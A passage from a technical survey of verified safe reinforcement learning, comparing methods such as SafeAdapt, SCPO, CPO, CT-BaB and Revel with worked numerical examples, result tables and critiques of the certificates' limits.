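then the most likely action is safe. The proof compares both groups of actions with 1/(k + 1):

1. The average probability of a safe action is p/k, which is more than 1/(k + 1). At least one safe action must therefore have a probability above 1/(k + 1).
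2. The unsafe actions together have probability 1 − p, which is less than 1/(k + 1). No single unsafe action can reach 1/(k + 1).

With three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75. A lower total doesn't settle the question, as these examples with three safe actions and one unsafe action show:

| Probabilities of the safe actions | Probability of the unsafe action | Total for safe actions | Most likely action |
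|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Safe |
| 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Safe |
| 0.24, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Unsafe |

Item 4 of Proposition 1 in the SafeAdapt paper states that a policy is unsafe whenever the total is at or below the threshold. The second row of the table and a counterexample in the paper's appendix both contradict this. Item 4 is probably a misprint, because the sentence after the proposition correctly describes low values as inconclusive. The certificate doesn't depend on item 4.

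When there is only one unsafe action, a total safe probability below 0.5 means the policy is unsafe, because the unsafe action then has more than half the probability. Between 0.5 and 0.75, raising the total can make a safe policy unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe actions, where the threshold is 2/3. Changing the safe probabilities from 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.38 and 0.23 raises the total from 0.60 to 0.61, but it also makes the unsafe action the most likely one, at 0.39. The optimiser therefore has to keep the total above the threshold, not just increase it.

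Many safe policies would fail this test if SafeAdapt applied it to their ordinary probabilities. Suppose one safe action has probability 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each. The safe action is the most likely, but its probability is below the threshold of 0.5. SafeAdapt therefore sharpens the probabilities before testing them. In this example, raising each one to the tenth power and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the safe action a probability of about 0.82, which passes. Sharpening never changes which actions are more likely than others, so a proof about the sharpened probabilities also holds for the policy's most likely action.

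### Results on two grid worlds

Frozen Lake is a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The holes are in different places in the source task and the new task, and part of the network's input identifies the task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. The input shows where the apples are but does not identify the task. The networks had two hidden layers, with 64 neurons per layer for Frozen Lake and 256 for Poisoned Apple, so interval bounds passed through few layers.

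Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO and with PPO plus Elastic Weight Consolidation. The table shows averages over ten random seeds after training on the new task, and includes the policy from before that training for comparison.

| Environment and method | Source task: share of critical states with a safe choice | Source task: share of safe runs | Source task: reward | New task: reward |
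|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4, before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
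| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt's rate of 1.00 in the critical states follows from the proof, so the experiments mainly test whether a policy kept inside the box can still learn. It could on these tasks, and in Frozen Lake all three methods reached the maximum reward on the new task.

A few wrong choices can make most runs unsafe. After ordinary PPO, the policy chose safely in 88% of Frozen Lake's critical states, which is what one wrong choice among eight states would give, but nine of the ten policies fell into a hole on the source task, presumably because the wrong choice lay on their route. The tenth avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. In Poisoned Apple, the two unprotected methods also made unsafe choices in some critical states, but none of the test runs visited those states, so test runs alone would have suggested that both methods had kept the policy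 safe.

SafeAdapt protects safety on the source task, but not reward. In Poisoned Apple, the agent's source-task reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with ordinary PPO. Each safe apple is worth 1, so the agent probably collects one apple where it used to collect two. An agent could meet the safety specification without collecting any apples, as long as it never moved towards a poisoned one. SafeAdapt preserved source-task reward better in Frozen Lake, where avoiding the holes is a large part of the task.

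To test larger grids, Anisimov and colleagues used Frozen Lake layouts of 4×4, 6×6 and 8×8 cells with the same network and training settings. SafeAdapt took safe actions in every critical state at all three sizes, while ordinary PPO did so in about half of them. SafeAdapt's reward on the new task was 1.00 on the two smaller grids and 0.88 on the largest, where the other methods still scored 1.00.

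The paper describes the 8×8 figures as averages over ten seeds, but each run scores either 0 or 1, so ten runs cannot average 0.88. The average and its standard deviation of 0.33 both match seven successes in eight runs, so two runs seem to be missing. If they stopped because the method found no safe source policy or no usable box, the true success rate would be lower.

### What SafeAdapt's certificate leaves out

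The certificate requires a finite list of critical states, which is easy to produce for a small grid. A machine described by ten quantities, each rounded to 100 levels, has 10^20 possible states, too many to check one at a time. Interval bounds can cover a range of states as well as a range of weights, so a verifier could in principle check large groups of states together, but the bounds would be looser and the safe box smaller. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

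The certificate also covers only greedy policies, which always choose the most likely action. PPO normally explores by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities. In the earlier example, where the one safe action has probability 0.25, the greedy choice is safe, but a policy that sampled from its unsharpened probabilities would choose an unsafe action three times in four. This doesn't matter if training takes place in simulation and the deployed policy is greedy, but the certificate wouldn't rule out unsafe actions by a robot that explores while in use.

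Someone must also supply the labels. Anisimov and colleagues argue that engineers can often name forbidden actions, such as moving towards an adjacent hole, without a full model of the environment. The engineers still need to know which outcomes are possible, though not how likely they are. On slippery ice, for example, a move alongside a hole might end in the hole, so that move would need an unsafe label too.

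SafeAdapt does not protect the agent from hazards that exist only in the new task, so the agent can fall into new holes while learning where they are. Labelling those holes in advance would not be enough to build a box that covers them, because SafeAdapt needs to start from weights that are already safe.

The two tests may also be easier than many real updates, because the network can usually tell from its input which task it is performing. In Frozen Lake the task label guarantees this, so a policy can learn to turn right at a given cell in one task and left in the other. If the input were identical in both tasks and the new task required an action that the source task forbids, no network in the box could choose that action. The theorem guarantees safety on the source task, but the box may not contain a good policy for either task.

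### Projection based on sampled checks

For a machine with continuous states, a Lyapunov function can replace the list of critical states. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) starts with a simple backup controller and a Lyapunov function V, which proves that the controller brings the system to its target. The paper adds a neural network whose output is zero before training, so the combined controller initially behaves exactly like the backup. Training then changes the network's weights, but close to the target the backup still acts alone.

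After an update, the combined controller must satisfy three conditions at every state in a certified region. Its control signal must be within the permitted limits, the next state must be in the region, and V must decrease by at least a fixed fraction of the decrease that the backup guarantees (the Lyapunov-margin constraint). Together, these conditions ensure that the system stays in the region and settles at the target, whichever states in the region the new policy visits.

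For example, suppose the next state is x + u, where u is the control signal, and the backup sets u = −0.5x. With V = x², each backup step reduces V from x² to 0.25x², a fall of 0.75x². If the new controller must keep a fifth of that margin, V must fall by at least 0.15x² per step. The next state can then be up to about 0.92 times the size of the current one, whereas the backup halves it, so the network's control signal can differ considerably from the backup's.

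Differentiating these conditions with respect to the weights may be impractical, but one can test any given weights by simulating the controller. Each test produces a number g for every constraint, and the constraint holds if g is at most zero. The method, called SCPO, uses the tests to correct each training step:

1. Calculate an ordinary gradient step and measure g at the weights it would produce. Save the result alongside those of recent steps.
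2. Look for a combination of the saved steps that comes as close as possible to the ordinary step while keeping a conservative estimate of every g at or below zero.
3. Measure g at the proposed weights. If any value is positive, make the estimate more conservative and try again.

The estimate in step 2 assumes that g is smooth, meaning that for a small weight change Δ, g differs from a straight-line prediction by at most (ℓ/2)·‖Δ‖², where the constant ℓ limits the curvature. The saved tests replace the unknown slope, and the smoothness assumption limits the resulting error. The search has one variable per saved step, however many weights the network has, and its constraints are convex, so a standard solver can find the best combination efficiently.

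The small network shows how this works. Its constraint is g = w·v − 1, which equals −0.2 at the original weights, w = 1 and v = 0.8. The unsafe update to w = 1.2 and v = 0.9 gives g = 0.08. Here ℓ is 1, and the squared length of the step is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If the method has saved only this step and takes a fraction t of it, the conservative condition is

−0.2·(1 − t) + 0.08·t + 0.025·(t² + t) ≤ 0.

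The largest allowed fraction, about 0.62, gives w = 1.125 and v = 0.862, with a maximum output of 0.970. This result is safe, but the smoothness margin reduces learning somewhat, since the true limit is about 0.73.

Nobody knows ℓ exactly for a real network, so Cao and colleagues estimate it from recent updates and increase the estimate when it proves too small. The final test in step 3 catches mistakes in the estimate, so every accepted policy passes all the tests.

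Those tests cover only a chosen set of scenarios, while the Lyapunov theorem requires the conditions to hold at every state in the region. Cao and colleagues describe the scenarios as a practical substitute for exhaustive verification, so the result is not a safety certificate in the sense used for SafeAdapt. Replacing the tests with a sound verifier would provide one, and some methods for training controllers use a verifier this way. The method must also test the uncorrected step, which may be unsafe, so the tests need a simulator or an accurate model.

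In the first of two experiments by Cao and colleagues, a network learned a wavy curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although the curve goes past those limits. The method checked the limits at 64 evenly spaced inputs. The network fitted the curve where it was within the limits and levelled off where the curve exceeded them, with no violations. A penalty with weight 1 did not prevent violations, even though it had access to the constraint's gradient.

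The second experiment used a double integrator, a simulated object whose position and velocity respond to a limited push. The network learned to imitate a deliberately aggressive and erratic expert, which failed to bring the object to its target from many starting states. After training, the network behaved more like the expert but could still stabilise the object from the same region of starting states as the backup controller. The system has only two state variables, and the results are plotted without averaging over repeated runs, so they show that the method can work but not how reliably. Cao and colleagues report that the projection is conservative, because it cannot generate new directions for improvement.

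### Staying close to a safe policy

Other methods limit how much each update changes the policy. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) bounds the probability that a new policy will violate a safety property by comparing its action probabilities with those of a safe base policy. If no action becomes more than r times as likely, then a run of T actions becomes at most r^T times as likely. Suppose the base policy fails in 0.1% of runs and r is 1.05. Over 100 steps, the new policy's failure rate is at most about 13%. Over 200 steps, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. This method doesn't require a list of dangerous states, but its guarantee is probabilistic and useful only for short tasks.

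In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) assign a cost to unsafe events and require a policy's expected total cost to be at most d. This allows individual failures. For example, if each fall has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, a policy that falls once in every ten runs meets the requirement, ignoring the discount on later costs.

At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward, subject to an estimated limit on cost and a limit δ on the average change in action probabilities. Both estimates use states that the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues prove that the error this causes is bounded, so the new policy's expected cost is at most

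d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

The discount factor γ gives less weight to later costs, and ε is the largest expected effect that the new policy's choice of action in any one state has on the cost that follows.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess over d can be as large as 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cost can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε is above about 0.07. The practical algorithm also relies on sampled data and simplified equations, so it can exceed the limit. When no update within the permitted change appears to satisfy the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost, but the policy may already have been unsafe by then.

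CPO nevertheless worked well in simulation. Achiam and colleagues trained a moving point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in a circle while staying within a narrower safe area. They also trained the point and the four-legged robot to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every experiment, while a primal-dual method often overshot the limit or was too cautious. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its weight. In the four-legged robot's circle task, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, and a weight of 5 prevented the robot from learning the task.

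Those experiments each used a single task. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested CPO on sequences of tasks. In one sequence, a simulated cheetah had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and it lost or regained a leg every million steps. In another, a robot arm closed a faucet, pushed a button and closed a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The table also includes Safe EWC, which combines Elastic Weight Consolidation with a penalty that subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The figures are averages over five seeds.

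| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with Elastic Weight Consolidation | 2,037 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Elastic Weight Consolidation alone did little for safety. CPO reduced the cheetah's safety cost by 93% compared with PPO, but its cost on the arm tasks jumped both times the task changed from the faucet to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraints when the reward changes. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14% of the arm tasks, so part of its low cost may come from doing less. Costs on the arm tasks also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations larger than the mean for every method in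 the table except Safe EWC.

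## Control simulations with a verifier inside the training loop

Cao and colleagues checked each proposed policy on a chosen set of scenarios. A sound verifier can cover every state in a region instead, and its output can guide the next update. Researchers have tried this mostly on small simulated machines, using a loop like this:

1. Choose weights for the controller.
2. Run the verifier on the controller together with a model of the machine.
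3. If the proof succeeds, stop.
4. If it fails, turn the verifier's output into feedback, update the weights and return to step 2.

### Counterexamples, distances and differentiable losses

A counterexample is a state in which the controller violates its specification. After the unsafe update to w = 1.2 and v = 0.9, the verifier might return x = 1, where the small network outputs 1.08. The training code adds this input to its data. The counterexample shows that the network fails at x = 1, but not whether it fails at other inputs.

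In this case, the controller is a distance of 0.08 from passing. That distance covers the whole input set but doesn't show which weights to change. To find out, the training code has to run the verifier again at nearby weights.

A differentiable loss treats the verifier's bound as a function of the weights. For the small network, IBP's upper bound is w·v, whose slope is 0.9 with respect to w and 1.2 with respect to v. Subtracting 0.04 times each slope from its weight gives w = 1.164 and v = 0.852. This single step lowers the maximum output to 0.992, which makes the network safe again.

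The choice of feedback matters most when a controller is safe but the verifier can't prove it. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1, but IBP's bound is 2. Suppose the two terms have trainable weights a = b = 1 and the output limit is 1.5. No counterexample exists, so counterexample training has nothing to correct and the proof still fails. A loss that measures how far the bound exceeds the limit is 0.5, and training can remove it by lowering a and b to 0.75. IBP can then prove the specification, but the network's largest output has also fallen by a quarter. This change wasn't needed for safety, since splitting the inputs at zero would have proved the original weights safe.

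### Scoring reachable sets

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, used distances. Their specification was a reach-avoid property, which requires a system to reach a goal set within a fixed time without entering an unsafe set. At each update, a verifier encloses the reachable set, and two scores measure how good it is:

- The safety score is the squared distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set. If they overlap, it is minus the size of the overlap.
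- The goal score is the size of the overlap between the reachable set and the goal set. If they don't overlap, it is minus the squared distance between them.

Training tries to raise a weighted sum of the two until both are positive. The paper also tests the Wasserstein distance on the reachable set at the final step. This is the least average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into another.

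The verifier provides no formula for the slope, so the method estimates it. It shifts the controller's parameters by a random amount p in both directions, computes both reachable sets, and divides the difference in their scores by 2p. The paper's pseudocode shifts all the parameters together, which makes individual estimates poor. In the small network at w = 1.2 and v = 0.9, shifting both weights by 0.01 in the same direction gives an estimated slope of 2.1 for each. Shifting them in opposite directions gives −0.3 for w and 0.3 for v. Averaging the two estimates for each weight gives the correct slopes, 0.9 for w and 1.2 for v, but a network with many weights would need many such estimates.

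Wang and colleagues tested two systems. In the first, a car approaches a slower one from behind and must brake before the gap becomes unsafe, then settle at a comfortable distance. Its linear controller had two parameters. The second was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test problem with two state variables, controlled by a network with one hidden layer of two neurons. The table compares the method with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with a linear quadratic regulator, a standard design from control theory. Its percentages come from 500 simulated runs.

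| System and method | Updates to converge | Safe runs | Runs that reached the goal | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, linear quadratic regulator | – | 73% | 27% | Unsafe |
| Car, DDPG | 13,600 | 99.8% | 99.8% | Inconclusive |
| Car, overlap and distance scores | 62 | 100% | 100% | Proved |
| Car, Wasserstein distance | 64 | 100% | 100% | Proved |
| Oscillator, DDPG | 13,700 | 100% | 79.2% | Inconclusive |
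| Oscillator, overlap and distance scores | 65 | 100% | 100% | Proved |
| Oscillator, Wasserstein distance | 55 | 100% | 100% | Proved |

The method needed about 200 times fewer updates than DDPG, but each one took far longer. When the method used the Wasserstein distance on the oscillator, an update took about 86 seconds on a laptop, so training a two-neuron controller took nearly 80 minutes. A tighter verifier setting raised the time per update to 115 seconds but cut the number of updates to about 40, so the total training time hardly changed.

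A positive goal score shows only that the reachable set touches the goal, so trajectories from some starting states might never reach it. After training, a further search therefore splits the starting set and keeps the pieces from which the verifier can prove the system will reach the goal. For one of the oscillator controllers, this narrowed the range of one starting coordinate, which was only 0.02 wide, to 60% of its original width.

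The method failed to train a neural controller for the car over 75 steps. The car has to brake and then accelerate, which requires a controller whose output changes sharply with the state. The reachable-set bounds became so loose that shifting the parameters no longer changed them, which made the estimated slope useless. The workaround used a neural network for the first six steps, to avoid the unsafe set, and a linear controller after that.

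### Training on counterexamples

A network can learn a barrier or Lyapunov function, and counterexample-guided training learns one together with the controller. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes the cycle as follows:

1. Train an initial controller.
2. Train the controller and the certificate function together until neither breaks any condition at the training points.
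3. Ask Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, for a state that violates one of the conditions.
4. If Marabou finds one, sample several points near it, add them to the training data and return to step 2. If none exists, stop.

Sampling several nearby points makes the networks less likely to correct a single point while leaving the points around it wrong. When the cycle stops, Marabou has proved the conditions for every state to which they apply, so the final pair of networks is a valid certificate.

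Nothing guarantees that the cycle will stop. Suppose the small network has a maximum output of 1.08, so inputs above about 0.926 violate the limit. Let the verifier return the midpoint of the violating range each time, and let training lower the product w·v just enough to correct the output there:

| Round | Counterexample | New maximum output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.963 | 1.038 |
| 2 | 0.981 | 1.019 |
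| 3 | 0.991 | 1.009 |

Each round halves the violating range, so training never eliminates it, even though a safe network exists and the verifier is perfect. In this example, adding a margin by lowering each counterexample's output to 0.99 instead of 1 makes the network safe after three rounds.

Margins don't always help. Correcting the controller's behavior at one state can break it at another because the same weights affect both. There may also be no controller of the chosen size that meets the specification. Even if there is one, the verifier may run out of time before confirming that it does.

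Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) report in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* that a certificate-based method produced a provably safe controller for a simulated spacecraft docking with another. The spacecraft must reach a small area around its target while staying below a speed limit that rises with distance from the target. Several methods based on reachable sets failed on the same problem.

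To make the docking task easier to verify, the researchers also reduced each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20, replaced smooth activations with ReLUs, and started the spacecraft within 5 metres of its target instead of 150. Within 5 metres, the speed limit is almost constant, between 0.20 and 0.21 metres per second, compared with about 0.51 at 150 metres. With this setup they proved that the spacecraft eventually docks, using k-induction, which examines k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state instead of tracing every path from the start.

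Mandal and colleagues describe Trainify, another training framework, as repeatedly retraining a controller to enlarge a set of states that is easy to verify. Trainify uses counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique that generally simplifies the model by grouping many states together and verifying the groups. A counterexample may be real, or it may arise only because a group contains states that behave differently. In the second case, the method splits the group and tries again.

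*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) compares its verification-guided method, Reintrainer, with Trainify. Trainify treats the network as a black box during verification, which should make each check faster, but Reintrainer needed fewer steps of experience on most tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning still took less total time to train because it does no verification.

### Differentiating through the verifier

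*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) criticizes counterexample training for not specifying which points to sample or how many. It instead trains on the verifier's bounds, which it computes with CROWN, a method that bounds each operation's output above and below by linear functions of its inputs. Combining these functions preserves some of the relations between variables that interval bound propagation (IBP) drops.

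For example, when t is between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is never above the line (t + 1)/2. Applying this bound to both terms of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives an upper bound of (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, which is half of IBP's bound.

CROWN's bounds consist of operations that training software can differentiate. One backward pass therefore gives the slope with respect to every weight, and the method doesn't need to run the verifier at shifted weights. At each training step, it encloses the next state in a box, uses that box as the set of possible inputs for the following step, and continues to the end of the planned run. The loss combines several measurements of these boxes:

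- how much each box overlaps the goal and the obstacles
- how far the centre of each box is from the goal
- the volume of each box
- how much the boxes change from one step to the next near the end of the run.

The controller receives no separate reward, so it learns the task entirely from these terms.

The first experiment used a unicycle model with two position coordinates and a heading. The controller had to steer past two obstacles to a goal in 24 steps, with each starting coordinate uncertain by 0.1. After 20,000 rounds of training, a network with three small hidden layers succeeded, and none of its boxes touched an obstacle. A linear controller with a constant term also avoided the obstacles in sampled runs, but its boxes overlapped an obstacle, so CROWN could not prove it safe.

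Chaudhury and colleagues trained one controller with a weight of 4 on the volume term and another with a weight of 0.05. The two moved the unicycle in almost the same way, but CROWN computed much tighter boxes for the controller with the larger weight, which made it easier to verify.

In another test, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22. Any state in the larger box therefore leads back into it at the next step, and so at every later step. This extends the proof from a fixed number of steps to unlimited time, as long as the model is right.

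The largest test used a quadrotor model with six variables, three for position and three for velocity. After 3,000 rounds of training, the boxes avoided both obstacles for all 20 steps. The controller sets accelerations directly and the model leaves out the aircraft's tilt, so the task is easier than flying a real quadrotor.

The paper gives training times only for the Van der Pol oscillator. Its method took 44.5 seconds, while the numerical slope estimates from Wang and colleagues took 187.6 seconds, about four times as long. But 187.6 seconds is still far less than the time implied by the original paper, so timings from the two papers are not comparable. The numerical method also performed poorly on the unicycle.

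The loss terms are penalties, so training can finish with a controller that violates its specification. The proof comes from checking the final boxes.

### Lengthening the proved horizon

Because overestimates compound from step to step, long horizons are the hardest to prove. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, therefore train for short horizons first:

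1. Start with a policy from ordinary safe reinforcement learning, and divide the starting states into cells.
2. For each cell, bound the state after one step. Train on the reward together with a penalty for cells whose bounds overlap the unsafe set.
3. Store the cells whose bounds come close to the unsafe set.
4. Repeat for two steps, three steps and so on, while continuing to penalise the stored cells.

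The stored cells help keep the controller safe at step 10 while it is trained on step 30. The method also reuses information from earlier verification runs, since one training update changes the controller only slightly.

The form of the penalty affects how well training can correct a violation. Suppose an obstacle covers positions 2 to 3 and the bounds place the system between l and u. The penalty that Wu and colleagues give as an example is

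max(u − 2, 0) · max(3 − l, 0).

For bounds of 2.1 and 2.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Shifting both bounds down by 0.1 reduces it to 0.2, so the penalty's gradient pushes the interval away from the other one. The same shift leaves the overlap between the two intervals at 0.2. A penalty on overlap alone would therefore shrink the interval without moving it away, although other loss terms might move it.

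Training spends a limited number of rounds on each horizon, then moves on even if some cells remain unproved, so one controller may not cover every starting state. Wu and colleagues keep that controller for the cells where the proof succeeded and train another for the rest. A saved controller's weights never change, so its certificate remains valid while other controllers are trained. The system has to select a controller based on its starting state.

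The experiments covered lane following, obstacle avoidance by a vehicle, and three drone tasks, one with moving obstacles. The paper reports proofs of safety over horizons up to ten times as long as those of five earlier methods. In simulation, the controllers also stayed safe for entire runs, well beyond the last proved step, but the certificate does not cover those later steps.

### Splitting the state space during training

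A Lyapunov certificate avoids a growing horizon because its conditions concern only one step. But these conditions must hold throughout a region, and bounds computed for the whole region at once are usually much too loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with CT-BaB, a method that uses branch and bound during training.

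Let B be the region under study, x the current state, x′ the next state, and V the Lyapunov function. The certificate covers the states in B where V(x) is below a threshold ρ, which form the region of attraction. The method measures violations by

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), max(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x), 0) + distance of x′ outside B},

where the last term adds up how far each coordinate of x′ goes past the sides of B. If g is at most zero throughout B, every state in the region of attraction leads to a next state inside B, and V falls by at least a fraction κ. The system then settles at its target.

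Training works as follows:

1. Divide B into boxes that together cover it.
2. Compute an upper bound on g for each box, and train the controller and V to reduce the positive bounds.
3. After each pass through the boxes, split every unproved one in half. Choose the direction that gives the two halves the lowest combined loss.
4. When training ends, give the boxes to a complete verifier, which splits the unproved ones further until it settles them or runs out of time.

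The loss also includes a term that rewards a large region of attraction. Without it, training could make V exceed ρ almost everywhere, and the certificate would hold only for a region too small to be useful. Another term penalizes actual violations found by searching each box. This removes most counterexamples early, and the bounds handle the rest.

Like the saved search tree in IVAN, the boxes in step 4 give the verifier a sound starting point, but the verifier must still prove each box for the final weights. A training step can introduce a violation in a box that had already passed, and the method then splits that box again.

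Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with an earlier counterexample-guided method by Yang and colleagues. In the systems marked "sensors only", the controller must estimate the state from sensor readings, so the number of variables includes the estimation errors.

| System (variables) | Counterexample method: training | Counterexample method: verification | CT-BaB: training | CT-BaB: verification | Growth in region of attraction |
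|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 8.4 min | 33 s | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 2.1× |
| Pendulum, sensors only (4) | 7.3 min | 94 s | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 2.0× |
| Path tracking (2) | 12.4 min | 39 s | 3.3 min | 3.0 s | 1.1× |
| Flat quadrotor (6) | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.5 h | 49 s | 16.5× |
| Flat quadrotor, sensors only (8) | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 164× |

CT-BaB verified every system faster, partly because it moved work into training. Total time rose for the pendulum with sensors only and for the six-variable quadrotor (from 1.24 to 1.51 hours), but it fell from about 9 hours to 2.8 on the largest system. Exporting the boxes was essential there, because the verifier had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the undivided region.

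Small gains in each direction multiply, so a region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The pendulum's region of attraction fills about 88% of the region under study, the six-variable quadrotor's about 1%, and the eight-variable quadrotor's about 0.1%. Some of this decline is geometric, since even the largest ellipsoid that fits inside an eight-dimensional box fills under 2% of it.

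The amount of splitting also grew quickly. For the six-variable quadrotor, training started with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million. For the eight-variable quadrotor, 94% of the boxes passed at the end of training, and the verifier then examined about 2.7 billion more pieces to complete the proof. The controllers had only eight neurons per hidden layer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only low-dimensional systems and that the final verification may fail even after further training.

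### What the final certificate covers

In these training loops, the certificate applies to the controller that passes the final check or, in the method of Wu and colleagues, to each saved controller. The controllers produced along the way may be unsafe. Wang and colleagues' algorithm starts with random parameters and stops at the first controller that passes, so all the earlier ones failed the check, although the paper says the system always stays in the safe region during learning. These failures cause no harm as long as training is simulated.

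Reintrainer also allows violations during training. On one pendulum property, it had more violations than other methods. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* describes these violations as acceptable because they helped the final controller meet the property.

A user could still run a certified controller while training continues. CROWN's bounds are sound for the weights used to compute them, so each round gives a new result for the current controller. The system could keep using the last controller that passed until another passes. None of these experiments tested this.

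The certificates also apply only to a model of the machine. Most of these methods assume equations that predict the next state exactly. Wu and colleagues use a ReLU network as the model, so their proof applies to a real vehicle only if the network predicts the vehicle's motion accurately enough.

Modelling error weakens what can be proved about a controller. Suppose the model predicts that the controller halves the state at every step, but the real next state can differ from the prediction by up to 0.1. The state still shrinks whenever its size is above 0.2, so the system ends up near its target but may never settle exactly there. Proving even this requires knowing that the error never exceeds 0.1.

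Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, include bounded disturbances in their model. They compute sets of states from which some permitted control can bring the system safely to its target, then train a network to steer through the centres of those sets. Because the network may not choose a safe control even when one exists, they assess the trained controller with conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs to give a statistical guarantee. This guarantee is weaker than a safety certificate. They demonstrate the method on a simple car model.

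### Safe behaviour throughout learning

A robot that learns by acting in the world needs every intermediate controller to be safe. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) designed Revel to meet this need in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. They considered it infeasible to verify a neural network repeatedly during learning, so Revel verifies a simpler controller, called a shield, and lets the network act only when its action is provably safe.

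The shield comes with an invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. The system never leaves this set while the shield is in control. Before each action, a monitor uses a worst-case model to bound the next state. If all possible next states lie in the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield acts instead.

For example, let the next state be x + u + d, where u is the control signal and d is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The shield sets u = −0.5x, and the invariant is the interval from −1 to 1. Suppose x = 0.8:

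- If the network proposes u = 0.05, the next state will be between 0.75 and 0.95, so the action goes ahead.
- If it proposes u = 0.15, the next state could be as high as 1.05. The shield sets u = −0.4 instead, which leads to a state between 0.3 and 0.5.

The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so any training step is safe, however much it changes the network, as long as the monitor and the shield stay in place.

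A fixed shield might block many useful actions, so Revel improves it as learning proceeds:

1. Train a network to imitate the current shield.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the monitor and the shield in control of safety.
3. Find a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible, prove it safe, and return to step 1.

The piecewise linear shields divide the states into regions and use a linear controller in each. During step 3, Revel restricts the parameters of these controllers to boxes in which a verifier has proved every controller safe. This is the same principle as a certified weight region, but the proof covers a few linear coefficients instead of a whole network.

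Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated control problems. They report that it kept exploration safe in many cases where constrained policy optimisation did not, and that it found better policies than methods with fixed shields.

The shield has a cost when it intervenes often, because the action then doesn't depend on the network and the network learns little from it. The paper's theorem bounds the shields' average excess cost, compared with the best possible policy of the same form, by a constant times

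σ·√(1/T + ε) + β + L·ζ.

T is the number of rounds, ε is the error in finding each new shield, and ζ is an upper bound on the probability that the shield intervenes. The slope estimates have noise σ and bias β, and L bounds how quickly the slope of the cost can change. More rounds reduce the 1/T term but not L·ζ, so frequent interventions can limit improvement however many rounds are run. The theorem also assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which would not be true in many control problems.

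Revel's proof applies to the real machine if the worst-case model includes everything the machine can do. An engineer has to supply that model, along with a first shield and its invariant. If a gust of wind pushes the machine harder than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds.

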